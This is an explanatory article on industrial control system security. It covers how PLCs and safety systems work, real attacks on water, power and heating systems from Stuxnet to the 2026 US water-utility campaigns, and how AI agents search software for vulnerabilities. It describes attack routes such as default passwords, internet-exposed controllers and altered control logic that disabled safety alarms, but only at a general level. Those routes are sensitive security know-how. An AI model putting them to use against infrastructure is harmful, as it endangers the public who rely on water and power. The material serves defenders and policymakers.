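# Industrial control system security and AI-driven vulnerability discovery

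## Industrial control systems and why they are hard to secure

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, instruments and networks that runs an industrial process, such as treating water or distributing electricity. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), which covers all hardware and software that monitors or changes something physical, including the heating and door locks of a large building. Information technology (IT), by contrast, usually means the office systems that store and move data. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats OT and IT security as separate problems, mainly because a failure in OT can injure people or wreck equipment.

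AI models can now search software for security flaws at a scale human researchers never managed. Engineers who repair industrial equipment and people who want to attack it can both use this ability. Its effect depends on the equipment, who maintains it, and whether an attacker needs a software flaw at all.

### From sensor to pump

A small water plant might draw water from a well, dose it with chlorine and pump it to a storage tank above a town. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads instruments and drives machinery. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level the staff have chosen. It starts the pump when the tank is low and stops it when the tank is full. The pump is an actuator, the part that acts on the process. Valves, motors and circuit breakers are also actuators.

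Engineers call this arrangement a control loop. The pump changes the level that the sensor measures, so the loop corrects itself continuously without human intervention. According to NIST, such loops have cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A second loop in the same plant measures the chlorine in the water and adjusts the dosing pump. PLCs are also common outside heavy industry. The Office of Water (2025) gives traffic lights, elevators, automatic doors and car washes as everyday examples.

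The controller runs two kinds of software, firmware and control logic. The firmware is the manufacturer's built-in software, which is usually published without its source code. It is identical on every unit of the same model and version, so a flaw in it is present everywhere the manufacturer sold that version. The control logic is the program that the plant loads, and it contains the rules for that plant's process, such as the level at which the pump starts, how long it must rest before restarting, and when to raise an alarm. A mistake in this logic affects only that plant. An engineer writes the logic on a workstation and sends it to the controller over the plant network.

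Staff monitor the process on an operator display, which shows levels, pump states and alarms and lets them change a set point or start a pump by hand. Where the equipment is spread over many sites, supervisory software called SCADA collects the readings at a control centre by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. In one of NIST's examples, the centre requests data from each site every 5 or 60 seconds. Between requests, the controller at each site runs the local process, so the well pump does not need an instruction from the centre each time it starts or stops.

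Processes that could hurt people have a safety system separate from the control system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. According to NIST, the formal version, called a safety instrumented system, is found mostly in refineries and in chemical and nuclear plants. A simpler version at the waterworks would shut off the chlorine feed above a certain concentration, regardless of what the main controller was doing. Engineers traditionally built safety systems with no connection to the control system so that a problem in one could not spread to the other. Some newer products let the two communicate, or combine them in one device from one manufacturer. This gives staff better information but makes the systems less independent.

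### Why office security practice does not carry over

NIST, which began revising its guide in January 2026, sets out the differences between the two kinds of system at length. The ones that matter most for security are these:

| | Office IT | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|
| Typical lifetime of a component | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer |
| Restarting a machine to fix a problem | Usually acceptable | Often unacceptable while the process runs |
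| Software updates | Prompt, often automated | Thorough testing, then an outage planned days or weeks ahead |
| Spare memory and computing power | Enough for added security software | Often too little |
| Technical support | A choice of suppliers | Usually a single manufacturer |

The problems that make industrial controllers hard to secure also make one another worse. An office laptop from 2012 was replaced long ago, while a controller from the same year may be halfway through its working life. Its designers may have left out password protection, encryption and error logging, and it may lack the memory to add them now. Its operating system may no longer receive updates. A plant that installs a third-party security product without the manufacturer's approval can lose service support.

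A crash can also do more damage in an industrial system than in an office one. *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever*, an essay by Nozomi Networks, which sells security monitoring for industrial sites, contrasts a system where a crash means a reboot with one where it means a turbine spinning out of control. Most failures are milder, but a controller that freezes can still overflow a tank if the pump is running, or leave a town short of water if the pump is off. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable, which rules out much of what an office security team does routinely.

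*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal departments and agencies, warns that many older systems cannot undergo active scanning or routine penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weak points) without risking downtime. Their logs are often minimal as well. An operator (the organisation that owns or runs a plant) may therefore have only a rough idea of how weak its defences are.

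### Protocols without authentication

The devices in the water plant communicate using protocols, which are agreed formats for messages such as "report the tank level" or "stop the pump". Many industrial protocols date from a time when only the plant's own machines were on the network. They have no authentication, so a device cannot check who sent a message, and no integrity checks, so it cannot detect whether someone altered the message on the way. A controller will therefore carry out a well-formed command to stop the pump whether it came from the operator display or from a stranger's laptop on the same network.

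Security specialists call these protocols insecure by design. The controller in that example is working as its specification requires, so the manufacturer has no programming mistake to correct.

More secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than twenty years. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors to find out why so few plants use them, and published the findings in February 2026. The main reason was cost. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, an article on the findings, reports that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally, sometimes with licence fees on top. Operators also worried about disrupting the industrial process. Certain protection messages in electrical equipment must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and an old device may be too slow to add a cryptographic signature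 in that time. Signatures also rely on digital certificates, which expire, and if someone forgets to renew one, a device could discard a safety message.

A weaker objection came from the many operators who took secure communication to mean encrypting everything, and who worried that their own staff would no longer be able to monitor traffic or trace faults. Signing a message proves who sent it and that nobody changed it, without hiding its contents as encryption does. CISA advises operators to sign widely and encrypt only where secrecy matters, such as when passwords cross the network. That would address the worry about monitoring but not the cost. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, expects the industry to be working around the old protocols for decades because the devices last so long (*CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators*,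 2026).

### How the isolation eroded

For a long time, isolation provided the security that the protocols lacked. Early control systems ran on specialised hardware with no outside connection, an arrangement known as an air gap, so an attacker generally had to be in the building. According to NIST, cheap standard networking then replaced the older proprietary technology, and operators used it to connect plants to company offices and give staff remote access.

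Operators had good reasons to connect their control systems. Water and sewer networks cover large areas, and remote control helps staff manage them, as Hinchman (2026) points out in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony to the US Congress for its audit body, the Government Accountability Office. At the example plant, remote control might mean that nobody has to drive out at night to restart a pump. The same connection gives attackers on the internet a possible way in.

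Links to the office network also make control systems harder to secure. Plants connect the two networks because managers want production figures. If staff use the same login credentials on both, an intruder who steals a password in the billing department can use it to enter the control system. CISA and its co-authors list shared credentials among the known routes from IT to OT.

Contractors are a third source of connections, and the hardest for an operator to keep track of. Manufacturers and system integrators (the firms that assemble and configure a plant's controls) often keep remote access for maintenance. CWEA's *WaterISAC’s Cybersecurity Fundamentals for Water and Wastewater Utilities* notes that many small and rural utilities outsource both their technology and its integration. In an alert of 30 July 2026, during a wave of attacks on US waterworks, CISA (2026) warned that attackers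 were reaching controllers through cellular modems that operators, vendors or integrators had installed and that might not appear in any inventory. CISA told even organisations with mature security to check for them. A controller on such a modem can be internet-exposed, meaning that anybody can reach it directly from the public internet, even if the plant's manager believes it is isolated.

The loss of isolation also weakens the case for leaving old software alone. Nozomi Networks' *Zero-Days at AI Speed* argues that rarely updating a plant's software was defensible only while the plant had an air gap and attackers needed weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. Nozomi has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells products that shield equipment that owners cannot update. However, NIST had already concluded that operators can no longer rely on the air gap.

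### Three ways to do harm

Suppose the firmware in the water plant's controller mishandles one unusual kind of message, and a person who sends it can get past the password. That flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of it. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the manufacturer does not know about it and so has no fix. Once the manufacturer finds out, it can write a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. The plant remains open to attack until somebody installs the patch, which usually means waiting for a planned outage. Until then, the operator can use a compensating control, such as a firewall that lets only known computers reach the controller.

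To exploit a software flaw of this kind, an attacker has to find it, often in firmware without source code, and then build an exploit that works reliably on the real device. The exploit can then be reused, because many plants use the same model. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buyers' guide by twelve agencies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, observes that attackers target particular products rather than particular organisations, since one weakness gives them victims across several sectors.

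Attackers don't need vulnerability research to exploit weak or default passwords. If a manufacturer ships every unit with the same password and the plant never changes it, anyone who knows the password and can reach the device can log in. This is also a vulnerability, but it comes from how the plant configured the device, and the plant can fix it by changing the password. CISA's regional staff told the Government Accountability Office that a lack of such basic measures was a significant challenge for water systems.

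The remaining route is to misuse the equipment's legitimate functions. Controllers are designed to accept new set points, start and stop pumps and load new control logic, and operator displays let people do these things. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees US water systems, and CISA warn that unauthorised remote users of an unsecured display could view and adjust a plant's settings in real time. The attackers in the July 2026 alert changed controllers' passwords to lock out staff and disconnected the devices from the network. Maintenance engineers sometimes have good reason to change passwords or disconnect devices. The results of the attacks included boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

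Most attacks on a physical process probably need this last route at some stage. A stolen password or a software flaw gets the attacker in, but the pump responds only to commands the controller can give, so an attacker who wants to flood or empty the tank has to issue those commands or get the controller to issue them. No patch removes the ability to change a set point, because the plant needs it, so other defences are needed. WaterWorld's *What recent cyberattacks reveal about securing water utility OT*, a trade-press article, mentions industry guidance on programming controllers to stay within safe operating limits. An independent safety system does a similar job from outside the controller. Staff can also switch to manual operation, which is how most of the utilities in those attacks kept the drinking water safe.

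A tool that searches code for flaws, whether a person or an AI model operates it, is directly relevant to only part of the problem. It can find flaws in firmware, but it makes little difference when a plant still uses default passwords or a protocol was not designed to verify who sent a message.

### Critical infrastructure and the people who run it

Governments pay special attention to control systems in what they call critical infrastructure. US law defines the term as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Congress adopted this wording soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The definition depends only on these consequences, regardless of who owns the asset or what technology runs it. European Union law instead refers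 to "essential" and "important" entities, categories that also include some manufacturers.

The US definition has been hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a federal database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos as well as nuclear power plants. A later, stricter list had 1,404 entries in 2021. In practice, officials mostly refer to 16 sectors, including energy, water, chemicals, transport, and food and agriculture. A town's waterworks belongs to a critical sector even though its failure would hardly debilitate the country. Water systems generally do not connect to one another as electricity networks do, so an outage tends to stay local.

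An organisation in a critical sector may have no security team. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, and federal programmes often depend on their willingness to take part. Water systems are the clearest example of the difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) counts nearly 49,500 US systems that supply the same homes year-round, and 81 percent of them, roughly 40,000, serve 3,300 people or fewer. A utility of that size has few customers to share the cost of a security specialist. Hinchman describes a shortage of workers across the sector, old equipment that is hard to protect, and budgets in which legal requirements for clean water can take priority over cybersecurity. Federal law requires larger systems to assess their risks, but assessment is voluntary for small ones.

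These small systems supply only 7 percent of the people whom community systems serve, but some large utilities also have weak security. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97 of them, which together supply about 26.6 million people. CISA's July 2026 alert likewise described attacks on water utilities of all sizes.

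Money is part of the reason industrial control systems are hard to secure, for operators of every size. In *Secure by Demand*, CISA and its partners write that the cost of industrial cybersecurity falls disproportionately on operators, although manufacturers are best able to make the products safer. An operator that buys a controller with a weak login and an unauthenticated protocol will pay for firewalls and monitoring around it for as long as the controller lasts.

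## How industrial control systems have been attacked

Attackers of industrial control systems differ in their aims, and even more in how well they understand the machinery. Some states want to break equipment or cut off a service. Others enter a network and stay hidden so they can do damage in a future conflict. Politically motivated groups mostly want publicity and will attack whatever plant they can reach. Criminals want a ransom, and they can stop a factory without touching its controllers by disabling its office computers. These categories overlap, since some self-described activists work for a government.

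### Sabotage by states

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is still the usual example of a highly skilled attack. This malware (malicious software) damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed while the operator displays showed normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and outside analysts think Stuxnet was the reason. Its developers used four zero-days in Windows, knew in detail how the plant's machines were arranged, and reached a site with no internet connection. Press reports attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged it.

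The first blackout caused by a cyberattack occurred on 23 December 2015, when attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, in some places for six hours. They had spent months inside the companies' networks, and that day they opened circuit breakers through the companies' own operator displays. Staff at one distributor watched the cursor move on a screen they could no longer control. The breakers worked as designed, and the attackers needed patience, coordination and some knowledge of how a grid runs. Crews restored power by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

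On 17 December 2016 the same group, which researchers call Sandworm, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time the attackers had written software that sent commands to the breakers in the grid's own protocols, which is harder than taking over a display. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, later argued that they had also tried to disable protective equipment so that engineers would damage the grid while restoring it. If so, the attempt failed. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over both blackouts and several other attacks.

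Triton, the 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, was potentially the most dangerous of these because it targeted a safety instrumented system, the last automatic protection against an explosion or a toxic release. The attackers installed malware that would have let them change how the safety controllers behaved, but they caused faults that led the controllers to shut down part of the plant. Nobody was hurt. Building the malware required detailed knowledge of a proprietary device, including a zero-day in its firmware. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute.

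The FrostyGoop malware took much less engineering but had a much larger effect on the public. In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost heating for nearly two days in sub-zero temperatures. Dragos, which described the malware that July, found that it sent ordinary commands in a common industrial protocol that has no authentication. The heating controllers then took inaccurate measurements and the system malfunctioned. Once the attackers had broken into the heating company's network, they could interfere with the controllers without needing a new flaw in them.

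These cases suggest that technical difficulty is a poor guide to harm. The two most demanding operations, Stuxnet and Triton, each targeted a single site and exploited unpatched flaws. The attacks that left large numbers of people without electricity or heat relied mainly on the equipment's intended functions. The cases do not show a steady trend towards easier attacks, since Triton came after the simpler attack of 2015.

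### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

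At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled the controllers that link each site's substation to the regional grid operator. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped at once.

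Much of this equipment still had its default passwords. Where an operator display had a different administrator password, the attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the machine undamaged. CERT Polska also found signs that the attackers had automated at least part of the destruction, which would help explain how they struck so many sites in a day.

At the large heat and power plant, intruders had been stealing information and studying the industrial automation systems since at least March 2025, although investigators could not fully confirm that the same people were responsible throughout. In December the attackers tried to erase the data on the organisation's computers. Security software detected and blocked the attempt, and the plant continued to supply heat.

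A smaller heat and power plant suffered more serious disruption. CERT Polska disclosed in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, that attackers had shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. This interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity at a site that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The staff responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heating. Investigators took more than three months to establish that the attackers had got in through a private mobile network, a route that CERT Polska believes nobody had seen in a real attack before.

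Investigators suspect the Russian state of the attacks on Polish energy facilities but disagree about which service was responsible. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group with links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos instead pointed to Sandworm, which is part of Russian military intelligence.

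### Access for later use

The months of quiet activity at the large Polish plant resemble what US officials say China has done on a wider scale. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the office networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Because the group's targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, the agencies concluded that it was positioning itself to disrupt operational technology in a crisis. China denies involvement.

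No one has publicly tied a physical effect to Volt Typhoon, so the view that it was preparing for an attack rests on an inference about its intentions. The group avoided notice largely by using legitimate accounts and software already on the victims' machines. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether it could also control an industrial process. Russia may be seeking similar access. In July 2026 the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, and its partners warned that Russian state-sponsored actors were threatening critical infrastructure networks and told device owners to secure their routers. Router access can be used for spying as well as sabotage, so this is weaker evidence of preparation for an attack.

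### Ransomware and stopped production

Criminals who use ransomware encrypt a victim's files and demand money to restore them, often threatening to publish stolen data as well. In May 2021 a gang did this to the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Investigators found no sign that the gang had reached the control system, but the company shut down the pipeline for several days as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol, and the company paid the gang about $4.4 million.

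The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production for about five weeks after a cyberattack in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades such events, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, much of it to suppliers and dealers. A modern factory depends on office systems to order parts, schedule work and ship what it makes, so a criminal can stop production without knowing anything about PLCs.

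Ransomware is the most common way for a cyberattack to interrupt industrial production. CISA's advisory *#StopRansomware* reports at least 210 victims of the RansomHub gang, from every critical infrastructure sector. The figure counts organisations that lost data or the use of their systems, but it doesn't show how many had to stop a physical process.

### Activists and the states behind them

In January 2024, attackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people, and a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of its activity online. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and water ran out for four hours before anybody noticed. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. Neither attack injured anyone, and both required little more than finding a poorly protected control panel.

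It is often unclear how independent such groups are. US prosecutors allege that the GRU founded and funded the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. For an operator, the attackers' motives may matter less than the access they obtain. David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd argues in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) that an intrusion begun to score political points can leave the attacker inside critical infrastructure.

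### The Iranian-affiliated campaigns

CyberAv3ngers also presented itself as an activist group, but the US government regards it as an affiliate of the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The main public account of its attacks and of a more recent campaign is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the FBI wrote with six other US agencies in April and updated on 22 July.

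CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices in the campaign it began in November 2023 against US-based controllers with built-in displays made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. The best-known victim was the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where the attackers defaced an operator display and tried to disrupt pumps and water pressure. The defaced screens drew most of the attention, but according to the FBI and its partners, the attackers also replaced valid control logic with their own, and investigators were still finding it in 2026.

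The more recent campaign has disrupted controllers since at least March 2026. Its victims include water and wastewater systems, energy organisations and local governments. The agencies attribute it to an Iranian-affiliated group and call the earlier CyberAv3ngers activity similar, but they do not attribute the new campaign to CyberAv3ngers. They think the escalation is probably a response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. The FBI linked several of the internet addresses to the group from January 2025, so some preparation came before the disruption.

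By July 2026 the agencies had observed the group targeting controllers from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens, and they warned that other brands might be at risk. The attackers copied the files that hold a controller's logic and settings, then changed or deleted parts of the logic. They also altered the data on operator displays. At one victim, they kept the logic that ran the normal process but added instructions that overrode its safety limits. The FBI and its partners found that the changes had disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without alerting anyone.

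In a small waterworks, a change like this might go unnoticed for weeks because the pump would fill the tank as usual and the display would look normal. If the water level rose too high, the pump would keep running and no alarm would sound. An independent safety system, if the plant had one, could still stop the pump.

The attackers did not need much skill to get in. The agencies describe opportunistic attacks on misconfigured controllers exposed to the internet and say they are not reporting a new vulnerability in the products. Changing a controller's logic while keeping the plant running is harder, because the attacker has to understand at least part of the process. Slowik, who now works at the security company Dataminr, considered the campaign more worrying than its earlier form because it involved more equipment brands, manipulated processes and weakened safety functions.

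The known consequences are modest relative to the access attackers gained. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but they do not give a total number of victims or describe any injuries. They do not mention attackers using AI in their notices on the 2026 attacks.

### Minnesota and the attacks of July 2026

Attacks reached Minnesota four days after the agencies updated their advisory. The state's IT agency announced that a "coordinated cyberattack" had targeted more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July. *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* (Vicens, 2026, Reuters) adds that four cities had issued notices about attacks on their networks. The agency used the word "attack" because investigators had found unauthorised access with malicious intent. As of 28 July, it knew of no city asking residents to change how they used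 water.

The attacks extended beyond Minnesota. The FBI and the EPA said in an FBI public notice of 30 July, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. Staff could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could not control it. The reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which is a health concern because it can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

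How badly a utility suffered depended largely on what the affected controller did, and also on whether staff could take over by hand. Losing a controller that only reports a tank level deprives staff of that reading, while losing one that runs a pump can interrupt the supply. At least one organisation found discrepancies in its control logic across several sites, so in some places the attackers may have done more than lock people out. The FBI also noticed that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims. If a contractor sets up every customer's equipment in the same way, an attacker who finds one weak installation may be able to attack the others by the same method.

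By 4 August at least 12 states had reported possible intrusions, according to ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026). ABC's sources named Iran as the prime suspect, though officials had not confirmed this. A Minnesota spokeswoman had told Reuters only that the timing, methods and targets resembled other coordinated incidents known to federal agencies. A memo to the water industry, obtained by DiMolfetta for *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026), mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence that it was responsible for the Minnesota attacks. The suspicion is reasonable because the attacks resemble the Iranian-affiliated campaign, but many other groups could also carry out simple attacks on exposed controllers, so the resemblance is weak evidence by itself.

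Accounts of the damage also differ. In late August, CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted during July. SecureWorld reports that, according to CISA, none of these attacks caused significant disruption, and describes them as largely attempts to gain access. That description seems inconsistent with the flooding reported to the FBI, and with the boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation in CISA's own July alert. One explanation is that "significant" refers to disruption at a national scale. In Michigan, for example, ABC News quotes state police as saying that all systems continued to operate safely. People in a small town who have to boil their water would probably still consider the disruption significant.

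That summer, the FBI advised American utilities to protect controllers that use cellular modems by putting them on isolated connections, such as private mobile networks. The attackers in Poland reached the smaller heat and power plant through such a network, because a configuration error let any device on it communicate with any other. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. Connecting a controller to a private network is still safer than exposing it to the whole internet, but only if the network's owner also restricts what the devices on it can reach.

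### What the incident figures miss

No organisation has a complete count of attacks on industrial control systems, and the published annual totals measure very different things. Dragos counted 1,693 ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in 2024, drawing heavily on the websites where gangs name victims to pressure them. This method can include a manufacturer that lost only its payroll files, and it tends to miss companies that paid before the gang named them.

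Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells equipment for isolating control networks, counts only deliberate, publicly reported attacks that had physical consequences. It found 76 for 2024, affecting about 1,000 sites. The Dragos total is about 22 times larger, mostly because attacks on industrial companies are far more common than attacks known to have stopped a process. Both companies benefit commercially when customers worry about attacks, but Waterfall's figure is probably too low because it relies on public reports.

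The official figures are also hard to compare. The 75 in the CyberAv3ngers campaign are devices, while CISA's total for July 2026 covers exposed systems that were targeted, whether or not the attackers succeeded. The FBI's figure of seven states depended on utilities recognising and reporting attacks. A small utility with no security staff might well mistake an attack that disables a controller for an ordinary breakdown.

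Even a large company can make that mistake. The Saudi plant had an unexplained shutdown in June 2017, about two months before the one that led investigators to Triton. Attackers can also destroy evidence, as they did at the Polish wind and solar farms, where CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of the compromised devices that connected the sites to the internet. The figures may also never include intruders who have gained access but not yet acted.

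Secrecy and slow investigations also delay disclosure. The attack on the smaller Polish plant stopped a turbine in December 2025, but the public did not learn of it until August 2026. An annual count for 2025 based on public reports and published before then could not have included it.

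## How AI searches for vulnerabilities and what it has found

Few people had the skill to find zero-days like those behind Stuxnet and Triton. AI models can now do much of the search for such flaws. They have found thousands of vulnerabilities in general-purpose software, including components that manufacturers build into industrial devices. Far fewer public results concern the firmware of industrial controllers.

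### How people looked for flaws before

The oldest method is to read the code. A researcher studies the part of a program that handles outside data, such as the code in a water plant's controller that unpacks messages from the operator display, and looks for a case the programmer forgot. For example, a message might be too long for the memory set aside for it and overwrite something the program needs. Skilled readers find subtle flaws this way, but they are scarce and slow, and programs can be very long. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers, phones and many embedded devices, has more than 30 million lines.

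Static analysis tools automate part of the work of reading code, which they examine without running it. One common type traces data from an outsider through the program and raises an alert if the data reaches a sensitive operation unchecked. The analysis has to allow for everything the program might conceivably do, so it also raises many alerts about things that cannot happen.

Fuzzing means running a program on random input, repeatedly altering the input, and recording any crash. A crash is good evidence of a real error. However, random input may never reach deeply buried code, and some errors do not cause a crash. For instance, a fuzzer would miss a login check that admits the wrong person, because the program keeps running normally. Researchers can also calculate which input would reach a particular line of code, but the calculation becomes unmanageable for large programs.

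*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux flaw that escaped all of these methods for more than four years. Google had fuzzed the kernel continuously since 2016, and developers had reviewed the code several times. The error occurred only when one part of the program sent network traffic while another changed the network's configuration. Fuzzers spend little effort on code that has stopped producing new behaviour, and few experts review code for timing errors of this kind. The Arizona State University researchers found the flaw by having an AI model pick out the related functions and point the fuzzer at them. Their AI-assisted work on the kernel has produced around 200 distinct crashes, more than 20 of which now have public vulnerability identifiers.

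### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. In vulnerability research, the model is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and its tools often include fuzzers and static analyzers. Bajaj and colleagues divide the work into five phases.

Suppose the manufacturer of the water plant's controller gives an agent the source code. The agent first surveys where outside data enters the program, how the parts fit together and which components came from elsewhere. It then narrows the search to the most likely kinds of flaw, perhaps memory errors in the code that unpacks messages. Next it forms a hypothesis, such as that one function never checks a message's length. To test this, it writes a message that should trigger the error, runs the program and examines the result. If the error doesn't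 occur, it gathers more evidence or drops the idea. Finally, someone acts on the confirmed flaw, for example by reporting or patching it.

Earlier machine-learning tools mostly predicted whether a piece of code looked vulnerable. An agent can check its prediction and change its approach. It can also use the names and comments that programmers leave in the code, which a fuzzer can't interpret. In the core of Apple's operating systems, according to a comment, the program should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the code beneath the comment did the opposite. The flaw was in Apple's software from September 2023 to March 2026. Anyone reading that passage could easily spot it, but a fuzzer would have needed an elaborate set-up to trigger it.

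Another Apple flaw, more than ten years old, appeared only during a complicated exchange between two computers. No existing software would act as the other computer in the required way, so the agent wrote its own. Writing such software could be useful for industrial protocols, where researchers have fewer ready-made tools.

### Where repair and attack separate

A defender and an attacker can do the same work until they confirm a flaw. The defender then finds the cause, writes a fix and checks that the error no longer occurs, while the attacker has to build an exploit that works reliably on machines in use, where other protections may interfere.

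The Linux flaw gives some idea of the difference in difficulty. Fixing it took a one-line change. Exploiting it was harder, and the agent spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's protections. A human expert then saw a way round it, using an unrelated part of the system, and the agent completed most of the remaining steps. The researchers did this to win a $10,000 bounty from Google, which pays for such demonstrations. They concluded that complex exploits against well-protected systems still need human expertise at critical points. They based this on Claude Opus 4.6, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

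The two uses also overlap, because an input that triggers a flaw both proves to a maintainer (a person who looks after an open-source project) that the report is genuine and gives an attacker a starting point for an exploit. If an AI model refused to produce such proof, it would be less useful to attackers, but defenders would find its reports harder to trust.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the defensive half of this process in a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched open-source software for planted flaws and wrote patches without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent and patched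 25 percent. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

That cost covers computing and the use of language models but not the engineers' time. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists spent $359,000 in total, including only $82,000 on language models. The systems probably owed much of their success to older methods such as fuzzing, which need a lot of computing power.

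The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of these, all in Java programs. They patched none of the six real flaws in C, the language of much embedded software. This could be chance, since there were so few cases and the teams did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

DARPA then offered prizes for work on software in everyday use. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by that March. One team found a vulnerability in U-Boot, a program that starts up many embedded devices, and another found flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let attackers cripple equipment common in critical infrastructure. Manufacturers that use these components can benefit without dealing with the researchers, but only if they put the corrected versions into their products.

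### Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos

The number of vulnerabilities found with AI rose sharply in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

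Outsiders can check little of what the partners found because most details remain private. Anthropic has published more about its own search of open-source software. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) gives these totals for all its Claude models as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
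| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported total includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers have patched about 12 percent of all reported findings. Anthropic said in May that several maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked it to slow down.

The security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,000 or so candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. The firms also count a finding as valid if someone had already reported it or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

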